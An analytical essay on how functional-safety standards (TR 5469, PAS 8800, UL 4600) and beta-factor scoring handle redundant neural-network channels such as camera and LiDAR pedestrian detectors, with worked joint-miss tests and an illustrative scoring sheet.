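This is the most useful passage for an assessor because it calls for evidence about both networks together. But no simulation can prove that the networks share no failures. Suppose a developer runs two detectors through 10,000 separate simulated encounters with pedestrians. The first misses 50 people, and the second finds all 50. The 95% upper limit on beta is then about 6%, which is higher than the 5% that IEC's draft table gives to the worst-defended logic systems. The true value may be far lower, but 50 failures are too few to show it. If the simulator contains no wheelchair users, the result also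 provides no evidence about them.

TR 5469 treats statistics more carefully in its next clause. Testing gives a confidence interval for the error rate, not a hard limit, and the interval is valid only if the test data resemble the inputs in service. The same clause recommends including extra examples of rare but dangerous events. This helps a developer find joint failures but distorts their measured rate unless someone corrects for it. Suppose dusk accounts for 1% of real encounters and half of the test set, and the two networks jointly miss 2% of pedestrians at dusk and 0.01% at other times. The joint miss rate is about 1% in the test but only 0.03% on the road. The assessor should therefore weight the results by how often each condition occurs in service, as with tests across an operational design domain.

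### The successor to TR 5469

ISO and IEC are developing a three-part technical specification, TS 22440, to follow TR 5469. An earlier ISO/IEC project for a single document ended in May 2024. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body, Part 1 will set requirements for using AI in safety functions, including architectural requirements. DIN describes Part 2 as guidance on the same subjects. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* will contain application examples. Voting on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026.

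Part 3 was still a project when that vote closed, and DIN lists Parts 1 and 2 as projects too. Their scope statements mention architectures but not independence between redundant elements. BSI says the series will include specific details on machine learning and consider how security threats affect safety. Until Part 1 appears, an applicant can cite TR 5469 only as guidance. Assessors mainly need to know whether Part 1 will add a test of sufficiency to the list of differences or just make the list compulsory.

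### ISO/PAS 8800: an argument for each project

PAS 8800 applies to AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. It covers random hardware errors, systematic errors and output insufficiencies, such as a working network that fails to recognise a wheelchair user. ISO published it in December 2024 and marked it for revision in February 2026, according to the ISO entry in the Serbian standards catalogue. The entry also lists two preliminary replacement projects, 8800-1 and 8800-2, as abandoned.

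The free preview of ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) contains the introduction and the table of contents. According to the introduction, AI has too many applications and changes too quickly for detailed requirements to be possible, so the document gives principles for building an assurance argument for each project. It adapts the redundancy patterns in TR 5469 to road vehicles but does not explicitly use that report's classes and usage levels.

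Clause 10 covers the choice of AI technologies and architectural and development measures. Its headings include general requirements, a procedure for refining the architecture, and examples of measures. Ansys, an engineering software company, summarises the clause as recommendations for selecting AI technologies. Annex G gives more examples, but it is informative and so adds no requirements. In the ISO draft of August 2024, the annex has about four pages on architectural redundancy, followed by a section on qualitative and quantitative analysis of architectures.

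Clause 13 covers safety analysis and, according to the introduction, concentrates on insufficiencies. These are the failures that two learned channels are most likely to share. Joint misses would fit naturally under the heading "Safety analysis based on the results of testing". But none of the clause's headings mentions common-cause or dependent failures, and the contents list shows no scoring table for redundancy.

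The dependent failure analysis in ISO 26262 could fill this gap, but PAS 8800 is only weakly linked to it. According to its August 2024 draft, PAS 8800 tailors Parts 4, 6 and 8 of ISO 26262, and the draft's annex on gaps for machine learning covers Parts 4 and 6. Neither list includes Part 9, which contains the rules on decomposition and dependent failures. The published introduction, however, refers to the whole ISO 26262 series. A developer with two networks should therefore carry out the dependent failure analysis and extend it to training data, pretrained weights and difficult scenes, even if PAS 8800 does not explicitly require this.

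Clause 11, on data, includes a safety analysis of datasets. If both networks were trained on the same images, or on different images with the same gaps, the developer can record the shared weakness in that analysis and refer to it in the safety analysis under clause 13.

### UL 4600: prompts that the applicant must answer

UL 4600 covers vehicles that drive themselves without human supervision. The third edition, dated 17 March 2023, added autonomous trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). In June 2026, the American National Standards Institute's standards shop still listed this edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), as the most recent.

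UL 4600 requires a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. Each requirement has a list of "prompt elements", topics for the applicant to consider. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* reports that every prompt element has one of four grades: mandatory, required, highly recommended or recommended. It quotes Nat Beuse, then head of safety at Uber's self-driving unit: "You can't pick up UL 4600 and design a vehicle to it."

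Under the scope statement in UL (2023), the safety case must consider all the prompts and argue that the risk is acceptable despite them. An applicant who excludes a difficult condition from the operational design domain must still argue that the exclusion is safe. In UL's example, a developer excludes snow, but the safety case must still show that the vehicle can stop in its lane if snow falls unexpectedly, and that this will happen rarely enough.

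A developer who excludes fog because both networks fail in it has the same obligation.

UL 4600 covers the effects of incomplete or biased data, including machine-learning training data, as well as misleading sensor data and defects in hardware and software. These include the main reasons two learned channels might fail together. An applicant can use conformance with ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 as part of the argument. The standard excludes safety credit for a human driver from its scope, so the safety case can't rely on someone in the car to brake when both networks miss a pedestrian.

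UL describes its requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient, and its prompt lists as incomplete. It expects design teams to add topics that matter for their own vehicle. An applicant who claims credit for diversity should therefore address shared pretrained weights, for example, even if no prompt mentions them.

### What an applicant must show for two diverse networks

Suppose an applicant claims that a camera network and a LiDAR network make a driverless taxi safer than either would alone.

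| | TR 5469 | PAS 8800 | UL 4600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of redundancy | One of three suggested architectures | One of the architectural measures a project can choose | Part of the argument that the taxi is safe |
| What the applicant should show | Verification, validation and simulation evidence against common-cause failures | A project-specific argument that the remaining risk is acceptably low | Answers to all the prompts, with evidence that the risk is acceptable |
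| How much diversity is enough | Asked but not answered | For the project to justify | For the applicant to justify |
| Points or beta factor | None in the clause on redundancy | No scoring table in the contents list | Prompts have grades, not points |

One set of joint test results can support a safety case under all three documents. The applicant runs both networks on the same encounters and reports each network's misses, the joint misses and the confidence limits for each condition. Under TR 5469, these results would be the evidence against common-cause failures. Under PAS 8800 they could go into the safety analysis, and under UL 4600 they would support the claim that the second network reduces the risk. If an applicant offers only a list of differences between the networks, the assessor has little reason to give credit under any of the three documents.

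### A recommendation, a prompt and a score

The three approaches treat separate training data differently. TR 5469 recommends it, but developers may ignore the recommendation, and a developer who splits one dataset at random can still say that the networks had different training data.

A prompt requires the applicant to address the topic even if both networks used the same data. The applicant might argue in the safety case that sharing the data is acceptable because both networks needed every available image of wheelchair users, and then use joint tests to show that the remaining risk is low. The assessor can reject this argument if the evidence is weak.

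Each scored item has a fixed value, so in the IEC method, using different designers who do not communicate earns 2 points even if they make the same mistakes. The points are also interchangeable. A team that loses those 2 points because its designers worked together can earn 3 by routing the signal cables separately. Separate cables would not answer a prompt about training data, however.

One advantage of scoring over prompts is that two assessors with the same facts should reach similar totals. With a safety case, they may disagree about whether an argument is convincing. UL 4600's four grades do not solve this problem, because they apply to the prompts and do not measure how much a defence reduces joint failures.

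### Nominal diversity and premature numbers

TR 5469 lists eight differences but gives no test of whether they are sufficient, which makes it easy to claim diversity that is mostly nominal. The first column below contains the eight differences, and the second gives a version of each that meets the wording but does little to stop two networks from missing the same pedestrians.

| Difference | Version with little benefit | Better evidence |
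|---|---|---|
| Teams | Two contractors fine-tune the same pretrained network | A record of everything the teams share |
| Labelling rules | Two sets of rules differ only in how tightly boxes fit | A comparison of who counts as a pedestrian under each |
| Problem formulation | One network draws boxes and the other outlines, for the same categories | Replays of each network's misses on the other |
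| Training data | Random halves of one dataset | Counts of each hazardous condition in both datasets |
| Hardware | The same network runs on two chips | Credit for the platform only |
| Sensing | Two identical cameras sit side by side | The share of one channel's misses that the other also misses |
| Self-checks | Both networks check their own confidence | The share of known joint misses that the checks catch |
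| AI technology | Two versions of one detector family | Error correlation on the same inputs |

An applicant could tick all eight rows with the versions in the second column. On paper, the networks would have different teams, data and hardware, but they might still fail together on most of the difficult images.

There is a good case for waiting before giving each difference a number. The benefit of a different architecture varies so much from pair to pair that any fixed number of points would be badly wrong for some pairs, and beta also changes with the mix of inputs. IEC's hardware points are another reason for caution, because the committee set them by judgement and later field data suggested that such judgement had been too optimistic.

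These are good reasons not to publish a universal score for each difference, but they do not justify accepting diversity without a test. A standard could require applicants to measure joint failures and compare the result with a target for their own system. TR 5469's clause on monitoring already contains the basis for this, since it derives acceptable failure rates from whole-system goals where absolute proof is impossible.

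Suppose a taxi may miss at most one pedestrian in a million encounters, and its camera network misses one in 1,000. The LiDAR network may then miss no more than 0.1% of the pedestrians the camera network misses. If a separate radar brake prevents 99% of the collisions that would follow a joint miss, that limit rises to 10%. To support the 10% limit with 95% confidence, the developer would need about 30,000 representative encounters without a joint miss. Supporting the 0.1% limit would take about three million. Two networks that are diverse enough for a taxi with the radar brake could therefore fall far short in a taxi without it.

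## Building and testing a scoring sheet for learned channels

An assessor who must score two networks today has to build a scoring sheet from separate findings, because there seems to be no published checklist for redundant learned channels. A company may have one in its internal procedures.

Two publications come close to a scoring sheet for learned channels. Govardhan Rao (2026), in *Towards An Improved β-factor Estimation for Safety-Critical Railway Systems*, lists artificial intelligence among the technologies that IEC's method should address and adds 33 questions to the method, but the sample questions on design control and staff training do not mention learned components. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades the independence of AI auditors and treats part of its scale as a coarse beta factor. Its Grade 3 requires a conventional verifier for the most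 important checks, because models from different vendors still share errors. This agrees with Bloomfield and Rushby's preference for a simple guard, but the scale is for AI systems that review other AI systems, and it uses grades instead of points.

The sheet below is an illustration and not an established method. Nobody has validated its point values.

### The sheet

1. Score the platform with Annex D, and apply the resulting beta only to hardware failures.
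2. Score the learned function on the six items below. These points help a developer choose between designs before the networks exist, and they do not convert to a beta.
3. Run both finished networks on the same encounters and count the joint misses, which give the learned function's beta. Without this test, use a beta of 1.

| Item | What earns the points | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Each channel has its own sensor, of the same type but with a different view | 2 |
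| Sensing principle | The sensors work on different physical principles, and either channel can brake alone | 10 |
| Data origin | The training data come from different places and recordings, and both sets cover the listed hazards | 3 |
| Shared weights | The networks have different architectures and no common pretrained weights | 3 |
| Task definition | Different people interpreted the requirements and wrote the labelling rules | 2 |
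| Update policy | The second network's update waits until the first has passed a joint test | 2 |

A pair gets only the higher of its scores for inputs and sensing principle, because different kinds of sensor always provide separate inputs. The maximum total is therefore 20.

The first two rows have some basis in measurements. In Nagao and Machida's simulation, a neighbouring camera prevented about a fifth of the failures, so it earns 2 points out of 10. For different sensing principles, the assessor awards 10 × (1 − ρ), where ρ is the error correlation from a trial or from the closest published figures. The other four maximums are guesses.

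Two copies of one network that share an input score zero in total, even with perfect labelling and updates, because they always fail together.

### Two pairs with opposite rankings

Pair A is two pedestrian detectors with different architectures. Separate teams built them, and they run in separate cabinets, but they share a camera feed and a public training dataset. Pair B is a camera network and a LiDAR network. One team trained them on separate data, and both run on one circuit board.

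The logic-system items on the hardware checklist that distinguish the pairs favour A:

| Annex D item | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| Separate circuit boards | 4 | 0 |
| Separate cabinets | 3 | 0 |
| Separately routed signal cables | 3 | 0 |
| Different designers who did not communicate | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 12 | 0 |

A's 3 points for cables are doubtful. The question, as Govardhan Rao reproduces it, requires the cables to run separately "at all positions", but both of A's channels depend on the cable from its one camera. A strict assessor would give A 9 points. B could earn the 3 points if its two sensor cables stay apart all the way to the board.

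Suppose each pair scores another 40 points on the rest of the checklist. Pair A then has 52 points and a beta of 2%, while pair B has 40 points and a beta of 5%. Reading the cable question strictly changes neither beta.

Other hardware items could help B. Under Annex D, sensors earn 7.5 points for using different physical principles, but a sensor with its own processor counts as part of the logic system, where that item does not apply. The machinery checklist that Festo reproduces would give B 20 points for diversity and A 15 for separation. But it also counts components from different manufacturers as diverse, so if A's computers come from two suppliers, A could also claim the 20 points and outscore B 35 to 20.

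The learned-function items favour B:

| Item | Pair A | Pair B | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs or sensing principle | 0 | 7 | A has one camera feed. For camera and LiDAR at 10–30 m, Cao and colleagues' counts give a ρ of about 0.29. |
| Data origin | 0 | 2 | A has one dataset. B has two, but the same team chose what to record. |
| Shared weights | 3 | 3 | Neither pair has common pretrained weights. |
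| Task definition | 0 | 0 | A's teams both use the public dataset's labels, and B's team wrote one set of rules. |
| Update policy | 2 | 0 | A's teams wait for a joint test, while B's team updates both networks together. |
| Total | 5 | 12 | |

The hardware total leaves out A's shared camera. If that camera fails, both channels lose their input, however far apart the cabinets are. The learned-function total leaves out B's shared board. It also does not measure accuracy, so a poor LiDAR network would get as many points as a good one.

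### Checking the scores against joint misses

Suppose an assessor runs both pairs through the same 50,000 encounters with pedestrians, labelled by people from outside the teams, and gets these results:

| | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| First network misses | 200 | 200 |
| Second network misses | 250 | 400 |
| Both miss | 90 | 40 |
| Share of the first network's misses that the second also misses | 45% | 20% |
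| 95% confidence interval for that share | 38–52% | 15–26% |

B is the safer pair in this example, even though its LiDAR network misses more pedestrians than either of A's networks.

The test also shows how many failures each pair's advantage prevents. If the vehicle must brake for one pedestrian an hour, A's networks fail together 1.8 × 10⁻³ times an hour and B's 0.8 × 10⁻³ times. In IEC's tabulated case, each hardware channel fails dangerously 5 × 10⁻⁷ times an hour, which gives a common-cause rate of 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ for A and 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ for B. A's better separation therefore prevents 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ failures an hour, compared with about 10⁻³ for B's better learned function. Even if every hardware failure disabled both of B's channels, the extra risk would be about 2,000 times smaller than the benefit of B's learned function.

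If the test had favoured A, the assessor should have believed the test and looked for the mistake in the points.

The assessor should count missed pedestrians separately from false alarms. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) compared AI judges that approve or reject work, and found that the correlation between two judges' errors could differ between good and bad work. By analogy, two detectors might raise unrelated false alarms but miss the same people.

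With three or more channels, testing pairs is not enough. Suppose each pair among three detectors fails together on 0.1% of inputs. All three fail together on 0.1% of inputs if those inputs are the same for every pair, but never if no two pairs share an input on which they fail. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* makes the same point about hardware, where models with the same pairwise beta agree on every pair but can differ for larger groups.

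### Measuring behaviour instead of counting labels

Labels such as "different family" do not reliably predict joint failure. In Nagao and Machida's tests, detectors from one family shared more errors than most pairs from different families, but the study of AI judges found no clear family effect after adjusting for ability and subject. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) also could not show that models from one family shared more error than others.

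Tieman and Markou tried to predict joint errors from ordinary behaviour. They collected 50 responses to each of 100 open-ended prompts from 38 language models, then measured how much it helped to compress two models' responses together. If C is the compressed length of a text, the distance between responses x and y is

NCD = [C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y))

If each response compresses to 1,000 bytes and the two together compress to 1,300, the distance is 0.3. Similar responses compress well together, so their distance is lower.

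Two responses can also look different just because they use different characters. To correct for this, Tieman and Markou shuffled the bytes of each response 20 times, measured the distances again, and removed the part of the original distance that the shuffled versions explained. They then compared the remaining distance with shared wrong answers on ten separate benchmarks.

Models that were further apart shared fewer wrong answers. The average rank correlation was −0.216, with a 95% interval from −0.309 to −0.122, after controlling for the models' ability and for similarity of meaning. It was negative on all ten benchmarks, although the interval excluded zero on only four.

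This is good evidence of a relationship but a poor basis for scoring a single pair, because a rank correlation of −0.216 explains less than 5% of the variation in ranks. The study also used text rather than images, and it did not test whether choosing distant models makes a group more reliable.

Its most useful result for a scoring sheet is that, before the correction for shuffled text, greater distance went with slightly more shared error (+0.101 after controlling for ability). A plausible diversity measure can therefore rank pairs in the wrong order, and the only way to detect this is to compare its scores with real joint errors.

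He and Yu (2026), in *The Honest Quorum Problem*, propose measuring the harmful outcome directly. They consider N AI validators that vote on changes to a computing system, such as giving an account more access. Up to f validators may be malicious. Among the others, e is the number of votes that a bad change could attract, set high enough that more votes are very unlikely. A good change might fail to get u of their votes. The number of votes needed for approval, q, must satisfy three conditions:

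- q > f + e, so that a bad change cannot pass
- q ≤ N − f − u, so that a good change can pass
- q > (N + f)/2, so that two conflicting changes cannot both pass

In the paper's example, at most one of seven validators is malicious. If all seven are copies of one model, e is 5 and u is 2. Blocking bad changes then requires a threshold of seven votes, but a good change is guaranteed only four, so no threshold works. With three model families, e drops to 2 and u to 1, and a threshold of five meets all the conditions.

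He and Yu report no experiment and invented these numbers to illustrate the method. But their rule for diversity would suit any scoring sheet. Using different models, providers or tools earns credit only if it measurably lowers e or u. For two detectors that can each trigger the brakes, the corresponding measure is how often both miss the same pedestrian.

### A common part and a varying part

Gujarati, Gopalakrishnan and Pattabiraman (2020), in *N-Version Programming for ML Components*, treat each copy of a network as having a common part, which is the same in every copy, and a varying part. A copy's reliability is a weighted geometric mean of the two. If d is the diversity percentage, written as a fraction, this means

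R = R_common^(1 − d) × R_varying^d

They argue that diverse networks are cheap because they need extra computing but little extra programming, so a system could run hundreds of them.

They took reliability figures from an earlier study of permanent faults in the chips that run neural networks. The reliability of one speech recognition network started at 77.4% and fell by about a tenth of its value with each fault. They calculated the reliability of up to 64 copies with a diversity of 50%. Adding copies always improved reliability if only two had to agree, but if a majority had to agree, it helped only up to a certain number of faults.

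These results apply to broken chips, not hard inputs. The model assumes that when copies run concurrently, faults do not make their common parts fail together. A hard image violates this assumption because every copy's common part receives the same image and fails.

The split is easy to adapt. Suppose the common part fails on a fraction c of inputs, and each varying part fails independently on a fraction v of the rest. If any of n copies can trigger the brakes,

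P(all fail) = c + (1 − c) vⁿ

With c at 0.2% and v at 1%, one copy fails on 1.2% of inputs and two fail together on 0.21%, giving a beta of about 18%. Ten copies still fail together on 0.2%. He and Yu similarly prove that adding cloned validators cannot reduce the risk below the probability of the event that misleads them all.

Experiments with language models suggest that the common part can be large. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* compared 15 models on estimation questions, and the errors of different models had a correlation of 0.591. A standard formula, which *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* also uses for auditors, gives the number of independent answers that n correlated ones are worth:

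n_eff = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Thirty answers are therefore worth about 1.65 independent ones, and adding more can never raise that above 1/ρ, or 1.7. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts from three companies' models on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. By the same formula, the three are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. Some of that correlation probably comes from events nobody could have predicted. Neither result applies directly to missed pedestrians.

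Gujarati and colleagues asked whether their split holds in practice. Results from Nagao and Machida's detectors suggest that it is too simple for hard inputs. One detector was wrong in 19.4% of cases, and two were both wrong in 9.6%. If the two were equally accurate, the adapted formula gives a common part of about 8.2%. Joint errors should then never fall below 8.2%, however many detectors are added, but with five detectors they fell to 4.4%.

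A better explanation is that difficulty varies by degree, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. An assessor can use the split to explain why each extra copy helps less, but should not treat a c estimated from two networks as a fixed lower limit.

### How scores go wrong

Like the nuclear spreadsheet, a scoring sheet for learned channels can count one difference several times. A new dataset can earn points for data origin and again for task definition, because its labels are new. Benchmark scores have the same problem. *BenchScope* (2026) analysed 4,576 language models on six benchmarks and found that the six scores behaved like about two independent measures. Two of the benchmarks had a correlation of 0.96, so a total score counts almost the same ability twice. The same analysis could find duplicate items on a checklist, but only after assessors had scored many pairs.

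**Letting good practice offset a shared input.** Govardhan Rao's extended method shows how easily this can happen. It rates ten defences and gives each a susceptibility score of 1 if fully supported, 5 if at least half supported, and 10 otherwise. Beta is the total divided by 100, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 20% or 30% that depends on the safety culture. Suppose a company with a strong safety culture has the worst rating for separation and the best for everything else:

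β = (10 + 9 × 1) / 100 × 10% = 1.9%

Two identical networks on one camera could get this result, even though their true beta for the learned function is 100%. The method caps beta at 30%, which may suit railway hardware but is too low for many pairs of networks.

An assessor can prevent some of this by reporting the items separately. In the illustrative sheet, A's 2 points for update policy should not make up for its zero for inputs. The assessor could compare pairs on the first four items and use task definition and update policy only to break ties.

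A scoring sheet can lead developers to design for points. In the example, moving B's networks to separate boards in separate cabinets would add 7 hardware points, raising B's score from 40 to 47 and lowering its beta from 5% to 2%. This may be worth doing, but it would prevent only 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ failures an hour. A's developer could mount a second identical camera beside the first and claim 2 points for inputs, even if low sun blinds both.

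Govardhan Rao's method also counts "not applicable" as a yes. That is sensible for a simple relay system, but a developer could mark a question about vibration as not applicable to a network's weights and get full credit.

Developers can also design for the joint test. If they retrain both networks on every image that both missed, the next result on those images will look excellent. The assessor should therefore keep the test recordings from the developers and replace any they have seen.

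### Whether uncalibrated points are worth having

The obvious objection to the sheet is that its points are opinion. Someone else could give 5 points for data origin and 1 for shared weights, with equally good arguments. A number also looks more reliable than a written judgement, so a manager may trust a score of 12 more than the guesses behind it justify.

A defender could reply that the hardware points were also uncalibrated, because IEC had no failure data for them, and engineers have still found them useful. This is a fair answer to anyone who accepts Annex D but rejects every new checklist for lack of data. A list also helps assessors remember to ask about the camera feed and the pretrained weights.

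But the comparison does not justify converting the new points to a beta, because judgement seems to have been too optimistic even for familiar hardware. Developers also have less reason to guess about networks. A shared hardware failure may take years to appear, but a developer can replay thousands of recorded encounters through two networks in a day.

Points are still useful when the channels cannot be tested, such as before the networks exist. They may also help when joint misses are too rare to measure, but only as a reason for more caution. If two pairs each complete 30,000 encounters without a joint miss, the assessor could require more testing of the pair that shares a camera. The points cannot show that the other pair's failure rate is below the limit the test supports.

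### What calibration would require

Govardhan Rao compared Annex D's points with 30 common-cause events from the railway company Alstom. Operational causes, such as incomplete documentation, accounted for 63% of the events but only 20% of the points. Design causes accounted for 34% of the events and 52% of the points.

This is a useful check for one company, but it does not show what the points should be, because records of failures don't include the failures that defences prevented. For example, only 3% of the events had environmental causes, which could mean that environmental testing is unimportant or that it works very well.

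Calibrating a sheet for learned channels would require a controlled experiment. Assessors would score many pairs before seeing any test results, and other people would then measure the joint misses on the same recordings. He and Yu's plan for testing AI validators varies one difference at a time. A similar plan for detectors might include one group of pairs that differ only in training data and another group that differ only in architecture.

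Researchers would need about 350 misses by the first network in each pair to distinguish a beta of 40% from one of 30%, with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If that network misses one pedestrian in 1,000, that means about 350,000 labelled encounters.

The experiment would also need many different networks. The spread of ρ among Nagao and Machida's pairs from different detector families suggests a standard deviation of about 0.12. With that spread, estimating the average effect of an architecture change to within 0.05 would take about 22 independent pairs. Seven detectors make 21 pairs, but the pairs are not independent, because one unusual detector affects all six pairs that include it. To handle this dependence, Tieman and Markou based their confidence intervals on the 38 models rather than the 703 pairs.

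The results would also go out of date. He and Yu suggest that a committee's measured risk should typically expire after 30 days, or immediately if any model changes. A point value averaged over many pairs should last longer, but it would still need checking when developers adopt new architectures or start training most detectors from the same pretrained network.
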